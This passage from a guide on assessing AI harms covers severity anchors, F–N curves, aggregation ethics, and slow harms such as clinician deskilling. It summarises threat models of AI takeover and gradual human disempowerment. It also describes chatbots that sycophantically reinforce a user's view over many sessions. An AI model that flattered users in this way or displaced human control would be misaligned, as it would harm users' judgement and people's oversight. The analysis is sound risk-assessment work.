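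The count of 18 risks is uncertain. The authors chose 10% only as a convenient reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The interval for false information extends below 10%. The main results give no intervals for the mitigation scenario, but if those intervals are about as wide as the others, all five risks rated above 10% in that scenario could also be below it.

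A reader also cannot add the risks together. With 18 risks at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. The experts did not estimate this combined chance, and the authors expect the outcomes to be correlated. For example, a war involving AI weapons could also centralise power and spread false information.

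It is also unclear whether some experts were rating single events or five-year totals, because the question was how likely each level of harm was "to occur" over five years. If AI-assisted fraud costs $25 billion a year, no single event comes near $100 billion, but the five-year total is $125 billion. One expert's published comment also refers to "the catastrophic $20B level", although that level was $100 billion on the final scale. The researchers had raised it from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

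### Testing the anchors against each other

The descriptions that define each level are called anchors. The experts were told to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a risk could count as catastrophic through deaths, financial loss or any of the other eight categories. This works only if the anchors on each row describe harms that are about equally bad.

The value of a statistical life provides one way to check. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values around this size when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, one million deaths correspond to

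1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 trillion

This is a hundred times the $100 billion that also counts as catastrophic. The same calculation shows how far apart the anchors are at the other levels, if "casualties" means deaths:

| Level begins at | Value of those deaths at $10 million each | Financial anchor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: 1 death | $10 million | $1 million | 10 |
| Severe: 100 deaths | $1 billion | $100 million | 10 |
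| Catastrophic: 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | $100 billion | 100 |

A financial loss can therefore reach the top level much more easily than a loss of life. Converted to deaths, $100 billion corresponds to 10,000, which is only "severe" in the physical column. An expert who expected a $150 billion financial crash and one who expected a pandemic with two million deaths would both have put their points on "catastrophic". The headline figure combines these answers, but most news readers will picture the pandemic when they see it.

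This only tests consistency and does not put a price on a disaster. The $10 million figure comes from choices about tiny risks, and nobody knows whether it applies to a disaster that kills a million people at once and could also destroy hospitals, governments and economies. The paper acknowledges that the anchors may be unequal and suggests that the severity of a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million.

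The anchors may also explain a discrepancy in the study. When each expert chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth, but it ranked twentieth by rated severity. The authors suggest that experts may care about something the scale does not capture, or that risks outside their own field seemed more alarming.

### Individual risk and societal risk

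Safety engineers avoid some of these problems by counting only deaths and measuring two kinds of risk. *Individual risk* is the chance per year that a hazard kills a particular person, such as someone who lives beside a chemical plant. *Societal risk* is the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. A remote plant with one neighbour may pose a high individual risk and almost no societal risk, while a gas store near a football stadium may pose a high societal risk and almost no risk to any particular spectator.

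In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, published criteria for both:

| Kind of risk | Intolerable if above | Broadly acceptable if below |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, for a worker | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Individual, for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Societal, for one accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 per year | No figure |

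Between the two limits, an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses a similar number of casualties but no frequency, so a developer can't tell from the law how unlikely such an incident has to be.

Engineers show societal risk on an F–N curve. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N *or more* people. Suppose a city is considering two AI systems. A driving assistant for its buses would cause an accident with one death every ten years, on average. A signalling system for its trams would cause an accident with one death every 20 years and a collision with 50 deaths every 1,000 years. The expected number of deaths per year is the same:

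- Buses: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- Trams: (0.05 × 1) + (0.001 × 50) = 0.1

Their F–N curves are very different:

| N | Buses: accidents per year with N or more deaths | Trams: accidents per year with N or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 51 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up F for every value of N gives the expected deaths again. For the trams, this is 0.051 plus 49 times 0.001, or 0.1. The trams' risk of one in 1,000 is five times the British limit for societal risk, which is one in 5,000. The buses are within the limit, though they would have more fatal accidents.

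Whether a society should worry more about one accident that kills 50 people than about 50 accidents that kill one person each is partly a political choice. Analysts often extend the British figure into a line on which an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants requires it to be a hundred times as rare. For accidents with 100 or more deaths, the British line allows one every 10,000 years, while the Dutch guideline allows one every ten million years. A single large disaster can destroy a whole community, which supports some extra caution, but the loss to a family whose child dies is just as great when no one else is killed.

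Assessors need to apply these criteria to AI with care, because the British societal limit covers one industrial site, while 200 cities might buy the same signalling software. Even if the failures were independent, one of the cities would have a 50-death collision about every five years. If a faulty update struck all 200 at once, the curve would extend to 10,000 deaths. An assessor should draw one curve for the city and another for everyone who uses the product. The supplier or a regulator is better placed to draw the second.

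The same problem affects a claim about the expert survey in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which says that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2.1% a year, roughly a hundred times the British limit for an accident with 50 deaths. The conclusion is reasonable if the experts are even close to right. But the published criteria, including the American dam guidelines the study cites, apply to single installations, whereas the survey covers the whole world's use of AI. The survey's catastrophes also include financial losses with no deaths.

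F–N curves are also limited because they count only deaths. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure on safety engineers to look beyond physical harm, particularly at how AI can reinforce systemic harms. An engineer could draw a similar curve for the number of people who wrongly lose a benefit, but it isn't clear what to count for loss of trust in the courts.

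### Whether many small harms outweigh a grave one

Adding up harms can give results that few people accept. Suppose an update to a popular chatbot wastes one minute of a billion people's time. The total is about 1,900 years, or 24 lifetimes of 80 years. If only the total matters, the update is as bad as something that takes 24 people's entire lives.

In a well-known 1998 example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a worker at a television station suffers painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon argued that they should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is comparable to his.

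Alastair Norcross, another philosopher, defended adding up small harms across people. Lower speed limits would save some lives, but most people still accept higher ones for shorter journeys, so we already let many small benefits outweigh a few deaths. Norcross also used a chain of comparisons. Many people would agree that one death is less bad than a large enough number of slightly lesser injuries, and that each of those injuries is less bad than many slightly milder ones. After enough steps, the chain implies that one death is less bad than a vast number of headaches, and anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which step is wrong.

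Defenders of Scanlon's view can answer the point about speed limits. Each driver gets a shorter journey in return for a tiny risk, so the people who might die also benefit from the rule. An assessor can likewise ask whether the people who benefit from an AI system also share its risks. A navigation app that saves its users time at a tiny risk to them resembles the speed limit. A fraud detector that saves every taxpayer two dollars by wrongly cutting off 300 families differs because those families bear nearly all the risk.

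Some philosophers take an intermediate position, in which lesser harms can outweigh a graver one only if they are close enough to it in severity. A thousand lost legs might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. This fits many people's judgements, but it requires a cutoff for what counts as close enough, and nobody has found an uncontroversial place to put it.

Under the United Nations principles on business and human rights, a company can't offset a failure to respect human rights in one area by supporting them in another. If a hospital's triage software saves time for 50,000 patients but refuses ten others because of their race, the hospital can't subtract that benefit from the harm to those ten.

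Small harms still matter. A thousand people who each lose a day's wages deserve compensation, and an assessor should report the total without letting it obscure a grave harm.

### People whom averages hide

An average can also make a grave harm look small. Suppose a water company's pump controller exposes a town's 100,000 residents to an average risk of death of one in a million per year. This is at the edge of what the British regulator calls broadly acceptable, and it amounts to 0.1 expected deaths a year. But if nearly all the risk falls on 100 residents who need a steady water supply for dialysis at home, each of them has about a one-in-1,000 chance of dying each year, which is ten times the limit for a member of the public.

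The assessor should therefore calculate the risk for the most exposed people as well as the average risk. Under the United Nations principles, companies should give special attention to groups at greater risk of vulnerability or marginalisation, and consult people a project might affect. The water company could ask the hospital how many patients have dialysis at home, and ask those patients how long they could manage without water.

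Measuring harm in money can also hide how badly people are affected. A $2,000 loss may annoy a surgeon but get a cleaner evicted, yet both count as $2,000. A system that takes small sums from poor households will therefore look less harmful than one that takes larger sums from rich ones. Recording each loss as a share of the household's monthly income would partly correct this, if the company can get the figures.

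### A profile instead of a single score

A profile describes the harm at each level without adding the levels together. Here is one for the Dutch benefits case, in which the model was only part of the cause because officials also demanded full repayment from parents who had made small mistakes.

| Level | Harm | How grave and how widespread | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Families lose benefits and fall into debt | Grave for each of thousands of families | Money can clear the debt, but can't restore years of hardship |
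| Group | People with a second nationality face more accusations | Grave, and concentrated in immigrant communities | Officials can remove the rule, but distrust may remain |
| Organisation | The tax authority has to review cases and pay compensation | Costly for one public body | Mostly, with money and staff |
| Society | The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 | National | A new government can take office, but trust may take years to recover |

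A decision-maker who saw only a single score of "severe" would not know that removing nationality from the model deals with part of the group harm, or that clearing the debts requires a separate programme. The profile also shows where to look for more evidence, since nobody can judge the lasting loss of trust from the number of affected families.

The main objection to profiles is that managers still have to choose, and a table with no total lets them pick whichever row supports their choice. The organisation can limit this by setting its rules before it sees the results. The EU's rules for financial firms take a similar approach to computer failures. Gomez and colleagues explain that these rules set separate thresholds for the number or share of clients affected, the duration, the number of countries and the cost. A hospital could likewise require its board to review any AI system that creates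 a risk of death above a stated limit or reaches level 3 in two categories. The second condition would catch cases like the deepfakes.

Assessors can sometimes compare profiles without weights. If one triage tool is at least as safe as another in every row and safer in one, the hospital should prefer it on safety grounds. If each is safer in some rows, the assessor can work out what the choice depends on. Suppose the first tool would cause one more death over ten years, while the second would expose the medical records of 400 more patients. The second tool is better unless 400 exposed records are worse than one death. The board can discuss that question without agreeing on a dollar value for a death.

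## Assessing harms that build up slowly or spread

Severity scales and F–N curves help only after someone has identified a harm, and a slow harm may begin as something too small to rate. Suppose a hospital buys software that helps doctors find growths in the bowel, and the doctors gradually become worse at finding them without it. This harms nobody until years later, when the software fails for a month, the doctors miss growths they would once have seen, and some patients develop cancer. To catch such a harm in time, an assessor must work out how the small early effect could lead to the large late one, and then measure whether it is happening.

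### Decisive and accumulative paths to catastrophe

Most accounts of how AI could cause human extinction describe one abrupt disaster, such as a superintelligent system taking control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive path and contrasts it with an accumulative path, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

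Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made news hard to trust, and mass surveillance has eroded confidence in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust turns into unrest, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The attack triggers the collapse, but a society without the earlier damage might have recovered from it.

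An assessor therefore has to estimate society's resilience as well as the frequency of shocks. Suppose a country has a 5% chance each year of an attack that cuts off its power, and a 1% chance of then failing to restore it before serious disorder begins. The yearly chance of both is 0.05%. If lost skills and distrust raise the second figure to 20%, the yearly chance of both rises twentyfold to 1%, even though attacks are no more frequent.

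Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. An assessor can use the accumulative model without deciding whether a collapse would be permanent, since even one that lasted ten years would be serious enough to assess.

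### What social media research adds

Harm can also build up in one person's life. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the chatbot may keep endorsing the same interpretation until the user finds it hard to consider any other. The paper offers this as a possible pattern to investigate and does not claim that it is common.

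Research on social media suggests why checking single replies would miss harms that build up slowly or spread. Every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows someone only one point of view. One study that Li and colleagues cite found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. Another found that social media use was associated with better mood in some adolescents and worse mood in others, a difference that an average could hide.

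Chatbots might strengthen such effects. A feed chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot can write a new argument to answer the user's latest objection, and some chatbots remember what the user said last month. Li and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because nobody has compared the size of the effects. In practice, they mainly warn against "trajectory neglect", which means underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. An assessor who finds nothing wrong in a sample of 1,000 chatbot replies has learned very little about how repeated conversations affect one person.

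### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how slow change could permanently deprive people of influence even without a triggering disaster. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, and also because the systems need their work. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated.
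3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its profits to lobby for weaker rules.
6. People could eventually lose the ability to affect important outcomes, or even to secure basic necessities.

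This argument doesn't require any AI system to have a hostile aim. Each company replaces staff with AI because its competitors do, and each government automates because its rivals might gain an advantage. Workers now receive about 60% of US national income, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so American businesses depend on people both to produce goods and to buy them. The argument is about what happens if that dependence ends.

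The early stages could look like success. Under what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, and crime may fall while citizens lose any real say in government. Someone who monitors only income and public services would report only improvement.

Much of the argument depends on the second step. Kulveit and colleagues support it by pointing to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to citizens because they don't need their taxes. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, which contradicts a simple version of this claim. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so its experience can't show what would happen in a country whose government no longer needed its people's labour.

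### Whether people would notice and respond

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the harm worse and leave out social reactions that could slow it down. Workers may strike, and voters may elect a government that restricts AI. People also act on what they expect, so a serious conflict over AI could break out before AI has taken many jobs, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". The objection makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but the alternative may be sudden conflict.

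The charge is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues propose ways for people to strengthen their influence. But neither account estimates how strong the resistance would be, which an assessor needs to know.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people may notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people regain their purchasing power but depend on the government for it. A country that restricts AI may also fall behind countries that don't.

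Societies have sometimes dealt with slow, worldwide harms. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recalls that scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators might destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out these chemicals, and it took effect in 1989. This is good evidence that people can act before such a harm becomes overwhelming, but it took them fifteen years. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, whereas limiting AI might require companies to give up much larger profits.

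Another objection is that chains like these are too complex to track. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. She gives a reason to monitor but leaves open which thresholds would signal danger. Without such thresholds, someone who believes the theory could count every decline as confirmation and dismiss any recovery as temporary.

Researchers can partly solve this by testing one link at a time. For example, the gradual disempowerment argument implies that as governments depend less on taxes from work, they will respond less to voters. Researchers could compare countries where workers' share of national income falls by different amounts, and check whether policy moves further from what voters want where the share falls more. If it doesn't, that link is weaker than the argument assumes.

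### From source to impact

Wisakanto and colleagues also break long causal chains into steps. Their framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power and aerospace, to general-purpose AI. Engineers can often estimate the risk from a power station by combining the known failure rates of its pumps and valves. AI assessors cannot start this way, because a neural network has no comparable parts and much of the harm may happen after its output leaves the computer.

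The framework provides a list of characteristics, or "aspects", in four categories:

- *Capabilities*: what the system can do, such as planning.
- *Domain knowledge*: what it knows about risky subjects, such as biology or cybersecurity.
- *Affordances*: what its surroundings allow, such as internet access or very fast operation.
- *Impact domains*: where harm ends up, whether in individuals, society or the natural world.

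The assessor imagines each aspect in turn at its highest plausible level, with the others unchanged, and looks for harms this would make possible. The assessor also considers harms from a system that works well, because tests for errors will not reveal them.

Next, the assessor traces a path from the system to the harm. Working forwards from a capability shows where it could lead, while working backwards from a harm may reveal other causes. To describe how a risk grows or spreads along the way, Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 mechanisms that they call propagation operators. These five are especially useful for slow harms, and the examples are illustrative:

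| Operator | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Small harms add up | A benefits system underpays each family by a few dollars every week |
| Accrual | A small chance becomes large over time | A failure that is unlikely in any one year becomes likely over the software's lifetime |
| Correlation | Many users suffer related harms | Every hospital with the same product misses the same kind of growth |
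| Compounding | Harm appears only when something else goes wrong | Lost skills matter when the software fails |
| Entrainment | Use creates pressure to keep using the system | A hospital books more patients than its doctors could examine unaided |

Finally, the assessor places each scenario in one of six severity bands, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. The assessor also states a time window and places the scenario in one of nine bands for its likelihood within that window, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion. A standard table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

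### One risk traced through the framework

The bowel software shows how this works. The framework's path has six elements:

| Element | In this example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The software takes over part of the doctor's mental work, which the framework lists as "cognitive offloading" |
| Hazard near the source | Doctors wait for the software to highlight growths and search less carefully |
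| Intermediate step | They find fewer growths when they work without it |
| Propagation operators | Entrainment, as the hospital comes to depend on the software, and compounding, when it fails |
| Hazard near the impact | Doctors miss growths during a month-long failure |
| Impact domain | Patients' health |

The assessor can now estimate each step separately. Suppose that over ten years there is a 60% chance that the doctors lose a substantial amount of skill. If they do, there is a 30% chance of a failure that lasts a month, and if that happens too, there is an 80% chance that at least one patient develops a cancer the doctors would otherwise have prevented. The chance of the whole chain is

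0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144, or about 14%

This harm falls in the highest likelihood band. Its severity is near the bottom of a scale that ends in global catastrophe, but the assessor should rate it higher if many hospitals use the same product.

Each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. If a hospital that depends on the software also stops paying for a backup, 30% may be too low. The breakdown also shows where to intervene. Cutting the 30% to 10% with a reliable backup would reduce the total to about 5%, and so would cutting the chance of losing skill from 60% to 20%.

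Working backwards from a harm can reveal a path that forward analysis missed. An assessor who starts from a late cancer diagnosis and asks how it could have happened may realise that newly trained doctors never learned to search without the software. Refresher courses for experienced doctors would not solve that problem.

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately choose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to "an excellent answer to the wrong question". This is sensible for slow harms, since assessors are more likely to leave them out than to misjudge them slightly. One drawback is that wide bands can hide progress. If a hospital cut a risk from 45% to 15%, the risk would stay in the same likelihood band, so the hospital should also keep the underlying estimates.

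The summary report has a more serious weakness for harms that add up, because it shows only the highest risk level for each group of scenarios. Rating an incident by its worst category creates the same problem. An assessor worried about accumulation should start with the separate table, which counts the scenarios at each severity and likelihood, and ask which of those scenarios could happen together.

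A full assessment also takes a lot of time and expertise. The framework includes less thorough versions, and a small hospital with one narrow product could reasonably trace three or four paths and skip the rest.

### Two other ways to structure the analysis

Chin describes six catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and gradual loss of control, along seven dimensions:

- *Intent*: whether anyone means to cause harm.
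- *Competency*: whether the system causes harm by succeeding or by failing.
- *Entity*: whether people or AI systems act.
- *Polarity*: whether one agent or several are involved.
- *Linearity*: whether the causes form a simple chain or include feedback.
- *Reach*: whether the harm affects outsiders.
- *Order*: whether the harm follows directly or results from an earlier effect.

Chin classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear. In Chin's pathway, capable AI comes into wide use and displaces workers, who can no longer afford basic necessities. People want the capabilities at the start of this pathway, so Chin places most safeguards later, such as support for people who lose their income. A developer can also limit the capability itself when a tool could help design a pathogen.

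The seven dimensions don't include time, so an assessor has to add latency and duration. The ratings also need care, because Chin rates gradual loss of control "variable" in both competency and order in the text, but "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. The scheme can help an assessor find risks and safeguards but not rank them, because it assigns no probabilities or severities.

Chin uses the Flash Crash of May 2010 as a historical parallel. Automated trading had spread for years before US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded within half an hour. The case shows how a slow change can create the conditions for a sudden event, but the quick recovery makes it a poor model for permanent loss.

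Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose assessing the society that receives an AI system instead of the system itself. They would measure a country's vulnerability (such as its reliance on digital services), its coping capacity (such as the number of trained emergency staff) and its adaptive capacity (such as plans to train more specialists). These measures address resilience, which is decisive in the accumulative model but missing from most assessments of AI products.

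So far the framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Its developers suggest that later versions could include over-reliance and loss of skill. A health ministry could start now by counting the hospitals that use the bowel software (vulnerability), finding out how many doctors can work well without it (coping), and checking whether medical training requires unaided practice (adaptation).

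The three methods have had very little testing:

| Method | What it produces | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Risk levels with written reasons | Experts reviewed it, and users began testing an early version of the workbook |
| Chin | Categories and diagrams of pathways | Comparison with historical cases |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Indicators of a country's resilience | A trial on Australia, without overall scores |

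No one in these tests compared the method's results with what later happened. The Australian trial identified specific weaknesses, such as gaps in the cybersecurity workforce. But Gandhi and colleagues had no standard for how much resilience is enough, so they could not say whether Australia was well prepared.

An easy first test would be to have two teams assess the same AI system and compare their estimates. If one team puts the probability of a harm at 20% and the other at 0.2%, the result depends more on the team than on the system. Until such tests exist, these methods are better for organising an assessor's reasoning than for producing reliable numbers.

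### What studies of slow effects have measured

Measurement can replace some of the guesses in a pathway. The best-known study of lost skill, published by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, examined four Polish centres that introduced the same kind of bowel software in late 2021. Doctors there then did some colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) with the software and others without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software's introduction with those from the three months after.

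The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Once they had it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Three months is too short to show whether the decline continues, levels off or reverses, so the six-point drop can't be scaled up to predict a year's loss.

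The result is still useful for estimating harm in the pathway. Suppose the region's hospitals do 2,000 colonoscopies during the month without software. A six-point drop means 120 patients go home with an adenoma the doctors would once have found. If one in 20 of these adenomas would later become cancer, and no later examination catches them, the failure leads to six cancers. The study provides much less evidence about the 60% chance of losing skill over ten years, which remains a judgement.

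A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about cause, though it concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers largely avoided this loss, which suggests that a product's design can matter as much as whether people use it.

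Evidence on emotional dependence is less clear. In a four-week trial, researchers from OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned 981 adults to use a chatbot by text or in one of two voice styles, and to have one of three types of conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. According to Li and colleagues, the updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes.

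That association has at least two explanations. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use a chatbot more. The researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so the trial cannot separate the two. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so it cannot show how they would have fared without one. A later trial could pay one randomly chosen group to use chatbots less for six months and then compare the groups.

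Two further studies that Li and colleagues cite seem to conflict. In one, which lasted a week, AI companions briefly reduced loneliness after use. In the other, a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot (one that agrees too readily) affected whom people went to for advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. Both findings could be true, since a conversation with a chatbot may comfort someone at the time and still make talking with a friend the next day seem like hard work.

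None of these studies of people lasted longer than a few months, but some harms may take ten years to build up. The studies were also too small to detect rare effects. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of users who become seriously dependent from 1% to 1.1%. In a trial with 500 people in each group, the expected number of dependent users would be 5.5 instead of 5, but among a billion users the same increase would mean another million dependent people.

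### Why incident reports miss these harms

People can file an incident report only when they can identify a specific failure. Even an excellent doctor misses some growths, so when the detection rate falls by six points, nobody can tell which of the missed growths the doctor would have found a year earlier. Each miss looks like ordinary bad luck, and no one has a reason to report it. A hospital would see no reports whether or not its doctors were losing skill, so the absence of reports is not evidence of safety.

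Li and colleagues give three reasons why slow harms go unnoticed. No striking moment draws attention to them. Their causes are hard to identify, because people's circumstances change for many reasons at once. They are also hard to measure, because someone has to choose the outcome, the period and the point of comparison. A dangerous answer from a chatbot has none of these problems, because anyone can copy it and send it to the developer.

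Better reporting forms can help a little. Li and colleagues suggest letting users describe a pattern without identifying one offending reply. A user could then report that a chatbot had agreed with them about everything for six months. But this works only if the person notices the problem, and a doctor whose skill is fading may feel as confident as ever. For harms like that, the organisation has to measure performance regularly, even if nobody complains.

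### What to record before deployment

The most important measurement must be made before the system is in use, because nobody can make it later. A hospital should record how many growths each doctor finds unaided, along with the patients' ages, the reasons for their examinations and the number of patients each doctor sees in a day. If detection falls, these records will help show whether the patients or the workload changed.

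A before-and-after comparison is stronger with a control group. Suppose a region plans to give the software to 20 hospitals over two years and draws lots for the order. The hospitals still waiting then show what would have happened without the software. Drawing lots requires little change to the rollout, because few organisations can install a new system everywhere on the same day.

The hospital also needs enough data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one rate (p₁) to another (p₂), at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly this many examinations in each period:

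n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 examinations before and 820 after. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 26.4% takes about 7,800 in each period. A single hospital may need years to collect that many, and most of the harm could be done by then. Hospitals that use the same product should therefore pool their results, and a regulator or professional body is well placed to organise this.

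A hospital that has installed the software can still measure its doctors' current performance and use it as a late baseline. It will not know how much skill they have already lost, but it can find out whether they are losing more.

### What to monitor afterwards

Monitoring should follow the pathway, starting with the first effect that anyone can measure. Waiting for cancers would take ten years, whereas unaided detection may change within months. The examples below are illustrative:

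| Slow harm | Baseline | What to monitor | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors lose skill | Unaided detection rate | The same rate every six months | Require regular practice without the software |
| Users become dependent on a chatbot | Loneliness and time spent with friends | The same people after three, six and twelve months | Change how the chatbot responds, and test the change |
| Many hospitals rely on one product | Number of hospitals and available alternatives | Market share and the time needed to switch | Keep a second supplier |
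| Staff stop checking the system | Share of planted errors they catch | The same test every year | Reduce workloads or restore a second check |

Measuring doctors' unaided skill raises an ethical problem if the software helps find cancer, because patients whose doctors work without it may receive worse care. The hospital can avoid this by testing doctors on recorded examinations with known answers. This test is less realistic because doctors know someone is watching, but it puts no patient at risk.

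Following the same people over time can reveal harm that an average would hide. But an assessor who checks 20 subgroups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if none of them has been harmed. The assessor should therefore choose a few groups in advance, such as teenagers or people who live alone, and confirm any surprising result with new data.

Monitoring can itself cause harm. A company might store years of intimate conversations to find out whether a chatbot is encouraging dependence. Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, obtaining consent and limiting how long anyone keeps it. The company may learn most of what it needs from a short survey every three months. Monitoring can also cause harm in hospitals, where doctors may avoid difficult patients if they expect punishment for a falling score, so it is better to use the results for training.

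Assessors have to measure the loss of human influence largely at national level. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking workers' share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how well democratic processes still affect policy. These measures would be more informative than economic growth or living standards, which could rise even as people lost control. Some are hard to define, however. For example, if a manager approves every recommendation from an AI system within five seconds, it is unclear whether the manager or the AI made the decision.

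An organisation can at least test this among its own staff. If staff overrule fewer recommendations over time, the system may have improved or they may have stopped checking. To find out which, the organisation can plant 20 known errors a year among the recommendations, with safeguards to stop them from taking effect. If staff catch 18 in the first year and 11 in the third, they have probably begun to approve recommendations without reading them.

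## A worked assessment of an AI system in an electricity grid

Ten neighbouring electricity utilities buy the same software from one vendor to forecast demand over the next few hours. When it forecasts a shortage, it sends commands to disconnect enough customers to keep the grid stable. This narrow system is fictional, but HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that utilities already use AI to balance load and detect anomalies.

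The software disconnects people needlessly if its forecast is too high. If the forecast is too low, it disconnects too few people, and lines and power stations may overload and shut down until the utility's whole area loses power.

### The inputs

All these inputs are illustrative, though research supports a realistic range for some of them:

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | 15 years | Length of the contract |
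| Size of each utility | 400,000 homes, 1 million people | Invented |
| Demand lost in a blackout | 1.5 GW per utility | Invented |
| Length of a blackout | 12 hours | Recent European blackouts |
| Cost of lost supply | $10,000 per MWh | A survey in Texas, rounded |
| Chance of a blackout caused by the software | 1% a year for each utility | Invented |
| Homes with a life-critical powered device | 1.4% | A survey in Germany |

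Twelve hours is close to the length of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The two countries lost about 31.5 GW, roughly twice what the ten utilities could lose together. *Knowledge gained from a 31-h power outage in Berlin Köpenick* describes a district that lost power for 31 hours. Most outages are much shorter. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* counts 231,174 US outages of at least one hour from 2018 to 2020, only 17,484 of which lasted at least eight hours.

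The cost figure comes from Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), a survey covering most of Texas. Households estimated what they would pay to avoid an outage, and businesses estimated what an outage would cost them. The average was $10,435 per MWh for an eight-hour outage and $13,581 for a sixteen-hour one, so $10,000 is slightly low for twelve hours. The average depends heavily on small businesses, which lose a lot of money per unit of electricity they go without. According to Utility Dive, the Texas regulator's staff gave small businesses less weight and proposed $30,000 per MWh for a one-hour outage instead of about $35,000.

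National figures are higher. *ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) estimates that an eight-hour outage costs businesses about $52,000 per MWh and households $3,070. If businesses use 60% of the electricity, the average is about $32,000 per MWh, so the true cost could be three times the figure used here.

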